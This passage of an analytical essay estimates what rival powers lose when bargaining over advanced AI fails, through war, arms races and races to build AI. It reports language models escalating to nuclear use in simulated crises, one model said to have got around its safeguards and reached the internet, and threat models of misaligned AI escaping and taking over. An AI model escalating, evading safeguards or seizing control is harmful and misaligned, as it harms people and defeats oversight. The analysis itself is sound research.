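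Numerical forecasts of nuclear war are scarce and weak. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a 2019 paper about testing leaves for toxins in case of famine, mentions two models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year. If that rate held, the chance over thirty years would be about 26 per cent.

But that rate describes the world as it is, where some bargains hold and others fail. The chance of war after a breakdown should be higher, and the losses a deal would avert depend on how far it exceeds the chance with a deal. If the yearly chance were 1 per cent with a deal and 2 per cent without one, the thirty-year chances would be 26 and 45 per cent, so the deal would prevent a war in about 19 cases out of 100.

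### Language models in simulated crises

No two powers have yet fought each other on the advice of advanced AI, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union, in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither player saw the other's choice before making its own. Occasionally an accident replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

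At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (limited strikes on the battlefield) in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened strategic strikes or went further. A press release from King's College London describes the 95 per cent as threats of nuclear strikes, but in Payne's paper the figure refers to actual use. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond what it had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to step back only a quarter of the time.

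GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Still, a government that expects its rival to complete a decisive AI system by a certain date would also face a deadline.

The results of a benchmark by Jensen and colleagues are less alarming. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers put each version of each scenario to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear option, nearly always a threat. Every model recommended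 using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random answers.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't fully explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because even a low rate of nuclear recommendations can add up to a high chance of nuclear use over the many decisions in a crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it.

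The rules of Payne's games probably explain much of the rest. The side that escalated further gained territory, which determined the winner, and players scored nothing for keeping their citizens alive. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to support all the findings statistically. Newer models have since replaced the three that played.

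Models' advice can also change for reasons that have little to do with the crisis. In the benchmark, all five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases, and in 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs but not others. Models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, and Payne's games were all in English.

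Neither study can supply a value for *w*, because both begin with a crisis already under way and the benchmark has no human answers for comparison. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract games between models reveal little about real escalation and favours detailed scenarios informed by exercises with people. The games are better evidence against the narrower assumption that a model which gives cautious advice in one test will keep giving it under pressure. If A and B both relied on such advice, the range of plausible values for *w* should be wider, even if its midpoint stayed the same.

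### Damage measured against the reachable universe

The estimates so far assume that the powers are competing for the world's output. For a power that values the whole reachable universe linearly, repairable damage matters very little, because by Ord's figures a year's delay in setting out reduces what it can reach by only about one part in 5 billion. If an average war delayed departure for the full twelve years of recovery, the loss would be about one part in 400 million. Fifty years without any progress would mean a loss of about one part in 100 million.

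A 1 per cent chance of extinction is as bad for such a power as a delay of about 50 million years, and avoiding even a one-in-100-million chance is worth about fifty years of standstill. This comparison holds even if humanity may never leave the solar system. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that it ever will, the expected losses from delay and from extinction both shrink to a tenth, so their ratio stays the same.

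A war can cause a permanent loss for one party but not for another. If it killed every human but left a working AI system and the means to maintain it, humans would have lost everything, while the AI could still use the prize. Such an AI would have no reason to accept a smaller share to avoid human extinction, unless it cared about people or needed them. An estimate for a dispute between humans and AI therefore needs two values of *x*, one for each side.

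War might also do lasting harm without killing everyone. Federle and colleagues found persistent declines in judicial independence, media freedom and fair elections in countries where wars took place. If the winner could use AI to make a wartime dictatorship permanent, people who valued a free society could lose most of what they wanted from the future, even after economic output recovered.

### Two ways to get the total wrong

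Suppose a breakdown in bargaining has a 20 per cent chance of leading to war, and one war in ten becomes a large nuclear war. A conventional war destroys 2 per cent of the value of future output, close to the historical average. A nuclear war destroys 38 per cent by halving output for thirty years, and also carries a 5 per cent chance of extinction. These probabilities are invented. The table shows the expected loss on each measure, assuming that repairs delay departure for space by twelve years after a conventional war and thirty after a nuclear one.

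| Source of loss | Future output, discounted at 5% | Reachable universe, valued linearly |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional war, later repaired | 0.0036 | less than 0.000000001 |
| Nuclear war, later repaired | 0.0072 | less than 0.000000001 |
| Extinction | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Total | 0.0118 | 0.0010 |

An analyst who considered only the typical war would multiply 0.2 by 0.02 and get a loss of 0.004. That is a third of the loss on the first measure and almost none of it on the second, because it leaves out nuclear war. Nine conventional wars are expected for each nuclear war, but the nuclear war adds more to the expected loss than those nine combined.

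The analyst has to work out the long-term loss for each outcome before taking the average. Averaging deaths first can hide a rare disaster even when the estimate includes it. For example, a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. The world recovered from that war, so an analyst who looked only at expected deaths would conclude that nothing permanent was at stake.

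The other common error is to treat a share of the economy as the same share of the prize. Bloomberg Economics' 9.6 per cent is a share of one year's GDP, and the same loss is about 0.5 per cent of discounted future output. A war that halves the economy destroys half the prize only if the prize is output and the economy never recovers.

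## Estimating the cost of arms and of an armed peace

Two powers that never fight can still lose much of the prize they are competing for, because each buys weapons largely to offset the other's. Economists estimate this loss with a contest model, in which each rival's share of the prize, or its chance of winning it, depends on its spending relative to the others'. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) credits the usual version to Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study the effort people put into winning favours such as a monopoly or a subsidy. Jack Hirshleifer developed it into a theory of armed conflict, and Stergios Skaperdas worked out which basic assumptions about fighting lead to Tullock's version.

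### How two equal rivals burn half the prize

Suppose A and B are equally strong and both want a prize worth *V*. A spends *a* on arms, B spends *b*, and A gets the fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the prize. After paying for its arms, A is left with

*V* × *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

One more dollar of arms raises A's fraction by *b*/(*a* + *b*)², which is worth *V* × *b*/(*a* + *b*)² to A. A keeps buying arms until that gain falls to one dollar, and B does the same. Because the two sides are equal, they spend the same amount. With *a* = *b*, the gain from the last dollar is *V*/(4*a*), and setting this equal to 1 gives *a* = *V*/4.

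If the prize is $100, each side spends $25 on arms, gets $50 and is left with $25. Together they spend half the prize on arms that cancel out. Both would be better off spending $10 each, but at that level an extra dollar would bring either side about $2.50, so neither would stop there. If one side had no arms, the other could take the whole prize for a few cents.

This can all happen without a war. Hirshleifer points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the fraction can represent either the probability of winning the whole prize or a share of it. In the second case, A and B divide the prize peacefully according to their strength, but still spend half its value on arms.

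Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version in which each rival divides its labour and land between making goods and making arms, and the arms determine who gets the goods. Two equal rivals again put half their resources into arms. A rival that is better at making goods gives up more of them for each weapon, so it makes fewer weapons. If A is four times as productive as B at making goods but no better at making arms, B makes twice as many arms as A and can expect two-thirds of all the goods. Advanced AI would probably make a rival better at producing both, in which case the rival that is better at making goods would lose less.

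### More rivals, less decisive weapons and unequal sides

When *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, whatever its size. Three rivals spend two-thirds of it, and ten spend nine-tenths, which leaves each of the ten with a hundredth of the prize instead of the tenth it could have had from an equal division. If the ten formed two equal blocs, the loss under this formula would fall to one half, provided that the members of each bloc could share their winnings without arming against each other. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups tends to reduce the total cost of conflict even when members fight over the winnings.

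The loss is smaller if extra spending does less to decide the outcome. Models usually represent this by raising each side's spending to a power *m*, so that A's fraction becomes *a*^*m*/(*a*^*m* + *b*^*m*). If A spends twice as much as B, its chance of winning is 67 per cent when *m* is 1 and 59 per cent when *m* is 0.5. Two equal rivals each spend *mV*/4, so when *m* is 0.5 their combined spending uses up a quarter of the prize's value. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to use data from real conflicts to measure how arms affect the odds, so any value of *m* for a contest over advanced AI is a guess.

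Inequality between the rivals also reduces the loss. Suppose A has an advantage, such as a strong defensive position, that would give it a 0.8 chance of winning if both sides spent the same amount. Each then spends 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of the prize, for a combined loss of 0.32. Both spend less than evenly matched rivals would because an extra dollar does less to change either side's chance of winning.

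| Contest | Share of the prize that the rivals burn |
|---|---|
| Two equal rivals | 0.50 |
| Three equal rivals | 0.67 |
| Ten equal rivals | 0.90 |
| Two equal rivals, *m* = 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A has a 0.8 chance | 0.32 |
| A has a 0.8 chance, *m* = 0.5 | 0.16 |
| A has a 0.99 chance | 0.02 |

These losses give A a reason to settle only if the offer comes early. Before anyone has bought arms, A expects the contest to leave it with 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64, and it would accept any secure share above that. Once A has paid for its arms, it cannot recover the 0.16 by signing. If using the arms would destroy nothing more, A will accept nothing less than 0.80.

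The formula also makes disarmament look harder than it may be, because it gives an unarmed side no chance against an opponent with a single rifle. Hirshleifer compared it with a formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' spending rather than the ratio, so an unarmed side keeps some chance of success. Two unarmed rivals may then both choose to stay unarmed if weapons are expensive for the advantage they bring.

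### What countries actually spend

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 per cent of global GDP. Spending has risen for eleven years in a row and by 41 per cent over the past decade. The United States spent $954 billion, or 3.1 per cent of its GDP, and China an estimated $336 billion, or 1.7 per cent.

These figures are all far below one half. But the model predicts that rivals will spend half the value of what they are contesting, and countries don't contest most of what they own. The United States and China have disputes about Taiwan, trade and influence in Asia, but neither is trying to take over the other's farms and hospitals. If the prize were worth 5 per cent of their combined output, two equal rivals would spend 2.5 per cent of that output.

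Many governments would gain little from conquest. *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) considers a democracy whose citizens would not exploit the people of a conquered country, and so have no greedy reason to invade. A neighboring dictator may have such a reason, which forces the democracy to pay for an army anyway. Two such democracies would have no such need to arm against each other.

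*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) argues that states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then deter an attack with few arms. As attack becomes easier, their welfare falls at first but later rises again.

Weapons also last, so a state need not rebuild its whole arsenal every year. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models two equal states that add to their arsenals step by step and can attack at any point. They stop building once neither could win by adding one more step before the other responded. If an attacker needs three times as many arms as the defender, they stop after a single step. If it needs only 1.5 times as many, they stop after three, and if 1.1 times is enough, they go on to eleven. When any lead at all brings victory, they never stop. (Real weapons wear out, so some spending continues even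 after a race ends.)

Ukraine shows what can happen when the prize is much larger. SIPRI estimates that the country spent 40 per cent of its GDP on its military in 2025, not counting military aid from other countries, up from 3.7 per cent in 2016. Russia, whose survival is less at stake, spent about 7.5 per cent in 2025. Ukraine's spending is close to the half that the model predicts when rivals are fighting over everything, though one country at war doesn't confirm the model.

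*War and Conflict in Economics*, a review of this kind of model, finds that laboratory and field evidence often supports its basic predictions but also raises important problems for it. The model predicts the direction of changes in spending more reliably than the level, so neither 2.5 per cent nor 50 per cent is a safe forecast for powers with advanced AI. If AI made it possible to win control of most of the world's future output, the contested share would grow, and today's low spending would be a poor guide to future spending.

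### How much AI investment counts as arms

SIPRI measures military spending, so its total leaves out most of what companies pay for chips, data centres and AI research. Some of that investment may improve a country's chances in a conflict. But a data centre can also run software for hospitals and customer service, so it would be wrong to count its whole cost as a loss.

An analyst should count what the powers spend only because they are rivals, minus the value of any useful goods that this extra spending produces. If AI investment were $1 trillion a year, a round, invented figure, it would be roughly 0.9 per cent of the world output of about $115 trillion implied by SIPRI's numbers. If a quarter of that investment would not happen under a secure agreement, and that quarter produced goods worth 60 per cent of its cost, the loss would be $100 billion a year. Adding this loss to military spending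 would raise the total from 2.5 to 2.6 per cent of world output, while adding the whole trillion would raise it to 3.4 per cent. If the investment were $2 trillion, both additions would double. SIPRI's total already includes military purchases of AI, so an analyst should not add them again.

On these figures, how AI investment is counted could change the estimate by about a third, but would leave it far below one half. That may not remain true, because rivals buy more arms when the arms partly pay for themselves. Suppose that every dollar A and B spend on computing power returns 50 cents in useful goods. In the simple contest over a $100 prize, an extra dollar of spending then costs each side only 50 cents, so each spends $50 instead of $25. Each gets $25 back in goods but still loses $25, the same amount it would have lost by buying tanks.

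This result assumes that each extra dollar is as productive as the one before and that nobody runs out of money. In practice, the hundredth data centre probably adds less to civilian output than the first, which limits the race but makes later spending in it more wasteful.

Competition between companies needs separate treatment. If two firms train similar models to win the same customers, they duplicate some work, but customers may get cheaper and better services. A firm's lost profit is a transfer if its customers gain the same amount. A data centre that fully pays for itself involves no deadweight loss but can still create danger, since B may respond by buying missiles, and the cost of those missiles does count. The estimate also excludes any harm from developers who neglect safety to finish first.

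### When peace costs more than war

A deal can fail even if war would be very destructive, because protecting the deal indefinitely may cost more than one decisive war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) cites President Eisenhower's 1953 letter to his secretary of state, written before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter an attack, but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would lead to war or dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment available.

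Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would destroy 30 per cent of the prize and end the rivalry for good. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the prize to A. If A and B instead split the prize evenly and spend 10 per cent of it on arms, A gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and prefers peace, but if arms take 20 per cent, A gets only 0.40 and prefers war. A prefers war to an even split whenever arms take more than 16 per cent of the prize.

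But A and B can still avoid war when arms cost 20 per cent of the prize if they change the split. War is worth 0.42 to A and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to B, a total of 0.70, while the armed peace leaves them 0.80 to share. Both do better than in war if A gets between 52.5 and 65 per cent of that 0.80. No division works once arms cost more than 30 per cent of the prize, the amount that war would destroy. At 35 per cent, peace leaves them only 0.65 to share, less than the 0.70 they expect from war.

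Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, states the general rule that the cost of peace is enough by itself to cause war if, and only if, it exceeds the cost of war. Powell adds that war becomes attractive at a lower cost of arms if a state can improve its odds by secretly arming for an attack. Suppose either side could raise its chance of winning by 0.05 in this way. Together they would then expect 0.77 from fighting instead of 0.70, and no division would satisfy both once arms cost more than 23 per cent.

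The contest model shows how such a heavy burden could arise. If two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize on arms, each is left with a quarter. Each would expect to gain more from a war at even odds, as long as the destruction and the arms needed to fight it took less than half the prize in total and the winner could then disarm.

In an earlier paper, *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000), Garfinkel and Skaperdas make a related argument that two well-informed and rational rivals may fight even though settling is better in the short run. A rival that does better today may also do better tomorrow, so its advantage compounds, and by settling each gives up the chance of a permanent lead. That chance is worth more to rivals who care more about the future, so patience, which usually helps people cooperate, makes them more willing to fight. McBride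 and Skaperdas tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014), and found that conflict became more likely as the future became more important.

Real figures make the objection harder to dismiss. A world that spent 2.5 per cent of its output on arms every year would give up 2.5 per cent of all its future output, whatever the discount rate. Using figures from Federle and colleagues and a discount rate of 5 per cent, an average conventional war costs the country where it is fought slightly less than that. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the war's cost falls to about 0.6 per cent of future output, because the damage is temporary.

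However, the comparison is too favourable to war. After beating B, A would still have to guard against other countries and control B. If A could stop only half of its military spending, it would save half as much. The figure for an average war also leaves out deaths and the risk of extinction, which for a power with linear values could outweigh centuries of savings on arms.

The best-developed historical case is the Iraq War of 2003. After the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States and its allies tried to contain Iraq with economic sanctions, troops stationed nearby, no-fly zones, weapons inspections and occasional air strikes. Coe argues that containment worked but was expensive, and that the United States went to war when it came to believe that containment was costlier than war. Other scholars argue that Saddam Hussein needed to stay vague about his weapons to deter Iran and rebels at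 home. Coe replies that Saddam would rather have faced those enemies than the United States, and that he opened up to inspectors once the American threat became credible in 2002.

Even if Coe is right about the motive, the decision depended on what American leaders expected the Iraq war to cost. American troops stayed in Iraq until 2011. A government that underestimates the cost of war, or the spending needed after winning, can go to war to escape a peace that would have cost less.

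### Making peace cheaper

A and B could avoid the war predicted by the costly-peace argument if they agreed to buy fewer arms, but each may be unable to trust the other's promises or to see what the other is building. In the example with even shares, cutting military spending from 20 to 10 per cent of the prize raises A's return from 0.40 to 0.45. If inspections cost another 2 per cent, A still gets 0.44, which is better than the 0.42 it expects from war. Coe accepts that a peace without these costs would be better for both sides than either war or an armed peace.

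Fearon's model of arms races shows why verification could help so much. How much each state builds depends on how much its rival could add before being noticed. If an attacker needs 1.5 times as many arms as the defender, each state stops at three times the amount its rival could build in secret. Inspections that halved the secret amount would also halve the arsenals both sides need. If inspectors could catch a build-up almost at once, small arsenals would be enough.

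By the same calculation, states would need larger arsenals if AI sped up production. If automated factories doubled what a state could build between two inspections, the arsenals needed for stability would also double, even if the inspectors were just as good as before. To keep the cost of peace from rising, inspectors would have to come twice as often or watch continuously. Fearon also finds that states may fight at the outset if the build-up needed for a stable peace is expensive enough, so verification introduced after the race has begun may come too late.

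Verification can depend on arms. In Iraq, inspections were part of containment, and the United States sometimes used air strikes or the threat of war to get inspectors in, so the inspectors were only part of the cost of inspection. If A and B needed forces worth 15 per cent of the prize to make each other admit inspectors, and spent another 2 per cent on the inspections, an even split of the rest would give A only 0.415 of the prize, slightly less than it expects from war. B would then have to offer A a little more than half, or the two would have to find a way to inspect each other that needed smaller forces.

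## Estimating the added risk from a race to build AI first

A race to build the most capable AI can endanger rivals as well as use up their money. A developer in a hurry may skip the work that would keep its system under control. If the system escapes or fails disastrously, the winner suffers along with everyone else. A rival that expects to lose may also attack the leading project before it succeeds.

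### Teams that trade safety for speed

Most models of this danger build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who succeeds when *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

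Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, at

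*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or take every precaution if that figure exceeds 1. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race has an even chance of ending in disaster.

A high *µ* means skill matters more than risk-taking. The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. At that value, a team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to half the largest possible gap in capability.

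| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The danger falls when teams are less hostile to each other, and it usually rises when more teams compete. It also rises when teams know how capable they are relative to their rivals, because a team that knows it is behind takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

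Knowing more about rivals can sometimes lower the risk, however. When *µ* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, two teams that know everything about each other face a 42 per cent chance of disaster, against 56 per cent if each knows only its own capability. More teams can also lower the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. When *µ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

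These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and its values for *µ* and *e* are not based on data.

### What newer models changed

In the 2013 model, each team picks a safety level once, and time has no effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models safety knowledge as building up month by month, so a slower lab knows more by the time its models become dangerous. Three labs choose how much computing power to put into making their models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each lab takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and arriving early improves its odds of commercial leadership.

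The three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during that time. If one rule held them all to the pace that was best for them jointly, this would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent.

Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, and tuned the contest between the labs so that they would choose the 18-month pace. If the risk starts at 25 per cent instead, the common rule cuts it to 3.8 per cent. A weaker rule that could delay arrival by at most twelve months would cut a 75 per cent risk only to 47 per cent, but it may be closer to a deal that powers could keep.

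Racing limits how much extra safety work reduces the risk. Gan finds that if every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the labs would respond by racing faster. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety work would bring the risk down to 4 per cent.

Gan also reaches a different result about information. If every lab published its findings on capability at once, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot share those capabilities, so their race continues. Gan reports that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. Inspections help rivals keep an agreement, and Armstrong's teams never had one, so the 2013 result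 is a poor argument against inspections.

Modellers disagree about whether fear of disaster can stop a race by itself. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be, because a party that expects its rival to run the same risk anyway cannot escape the disaster by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh find that two equally advanced firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown when the danger is low, but that a high enough danger rules out perpetual racing.

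*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Whether it does depends partly on how much better winning is than losing safely. Suppose racing would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 100% but cut its chance of avoiding disaster from 100% to 85%, the level the paper assumes for racers. If winning safely is worth 1 and disaster 0, racing is the better choice only when losing safely is worth less than 0.70.

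People may not weigh the odds this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, after which the game had a one in five chance of ending each time. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. Governments might react similarly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

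### Attacks on a rival's project

A power that expects to lose the race could instead try to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will threaten to sabotage any foreign project that could give its owner overwhelming power. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Unlike nuclear mutual assured destruction, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat to disable a project before it succeeds.

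States could sabotage each other's AI projects, starting with hacking and escalating to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that today's projects are vulnerable to all of these attacks because their buildings are enormous, their security is lax and their supply chains are fragile. They want states to agree on steps of escalation, discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, and let each other verify what they are building. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be a large fleet of AI systems designing its own successors without people.

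Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. David Abecassis argues that AI could improve itself so fast, within days or weeks, that rivals would have no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. They also say that any race to superintelligence carries a danger of premature attacks based on bad intelligence, with or without their proposal. That may be true, but a policy of keeping projects vulnerable to attack also leaves them vulnerable to mistaken attacks.

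In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough odds for a scenario in which the United States leads in AI. Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and after such a delay, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent.

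The same odds imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Some of those cases would end in war, and others with the project continuing underground. The destroyed data centres would be worth only a small part of the prize, so most of the expected loss from sabotage comes from the chance that it leads to full-scale war. The overall probability of war after a breakdown should include that chance.

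### What one side's restraint achieves

If a developer could make the race much safer by slowing down alone, A and B would have less need for a deal. A delay in November 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a test of this. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. OpenAI had delayed training in September, after one of its models got around safeguards and reached the internet.

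*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei on Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the files that contain the trained model. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

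The six-week delay probably postponed dangerous capabilities by far less than six weeks, because Anthropic held back one training run while its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. If that wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes legislation requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which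 is longer than the American lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement.

In Gan's model, a one-month delay by all three labs at racing speed lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points if that chance is 75 per cent, and by about 1.3 points if it is 25 per cent. This roughly suggests that a delay of two and a half days at just one of the labs would lower it by only around 0.04 to 0.06 of a point, if rivals did not react.

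Even much stronger restraint by one lab would reduce the risk far less than a joint rule. If one of Gan's three labs cut its capability research almost to nothing, the other two would slow down only partly, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three.

Restraint might also spread by example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that rivals became more interested in Anthropic's safety practices when recruits told them those practices had decided where they chose to work. This effect could matter more than the two or three days, but the evidence for it is one chief executive's account of his own company. Restraint can also spread this way only if outsiders can recognise it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell a real pause from the normal gap between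 two training runs.

### What competition can bring

A slower race also delays medicines, scientific discoveries and relief from poverty, which Amodei gives as a reason not to stop AI development altogether. Suppose advanced AI would arrive in 18 months and immediately double world output for good. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a one-year delay would reduce the value of all future output by about 2.3 per cent. Gan's full common rule, which delays AI's arrival by 51 months, would reduce that value by about 9 per cent.

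On that measure, cutting the risk of a total loss by 5 percentage points justifies a delay of a little over two years. If the common rule cut the risk by only that much, its 51-month delay would be too long. A power that values the reachable universe linearly would still accept the delay, because it would lose less than one part in a billion of that value by waiting.

Competition can also prevent one party from controlling everything. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, which reduces the danger in most versions of their model. But if every serious project merged, nobody would be left to resist the owners. The merger would also eliminate the rivals that people could flee to in Thompson's model. Amodei worries in particular that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

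These benefits come from having several developers, who need not move at full speed. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. A deal between A and B that gave one of them the only project would lose these benefits, and the estimate should count that loss against the deal.

### From an added risk to a destroyed share

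Only the risk that the race adds belongs in *d*. Suppose the chance of a disaster that destroys everything is 10 per cent with a race and 5 per cent with a deal. The race adds 5 points. But even with a deal, the prize is worth only 0.95 of what it would be without any risk. The destroyed share is therefore 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. In general,

*d* = (risk with a race − risk with a deal)/(1 − risk with a deal).

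The table's figures apply if a disaster would destroy the whole prize and A has a 0.8 chance of winning if no disaster occurs. If a disaster would destroy only a tenth of the prize, 5 added percentage points of risk would mean an expected loss of about 0.005 of the prize.

| Case | Risk with a race | Risk with a deal | *d* | Least A would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five added points | 10% | 5% | 0.053 | 0.76 |
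| Gan, lower risk | 25% | 3.8% | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Gan, higher risk, delay of at most 12 months | 75% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Gan, higher risk, full common rule | 75% | 5.8% | 0.73 | 0.21 |

Five added points lower A's demand only from 0.80 to 0.76, which is still far from an even split.

The evidence does not settle which row is closest to the truth. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent, a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and two estimates of 75 per cent for very fast development with little caution. These are informed guesses about different events, and they describe the total risk, so an analyst still has to guess how much of it a deal would remove. If the total is 10 per cent, the race cannot add more than 10 percentage points, and it might add less than one.

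If one of the powers is an AI system, each side needs a separate estimate, as it does for war, because a system that escapes and takes over may keep most of the prize.

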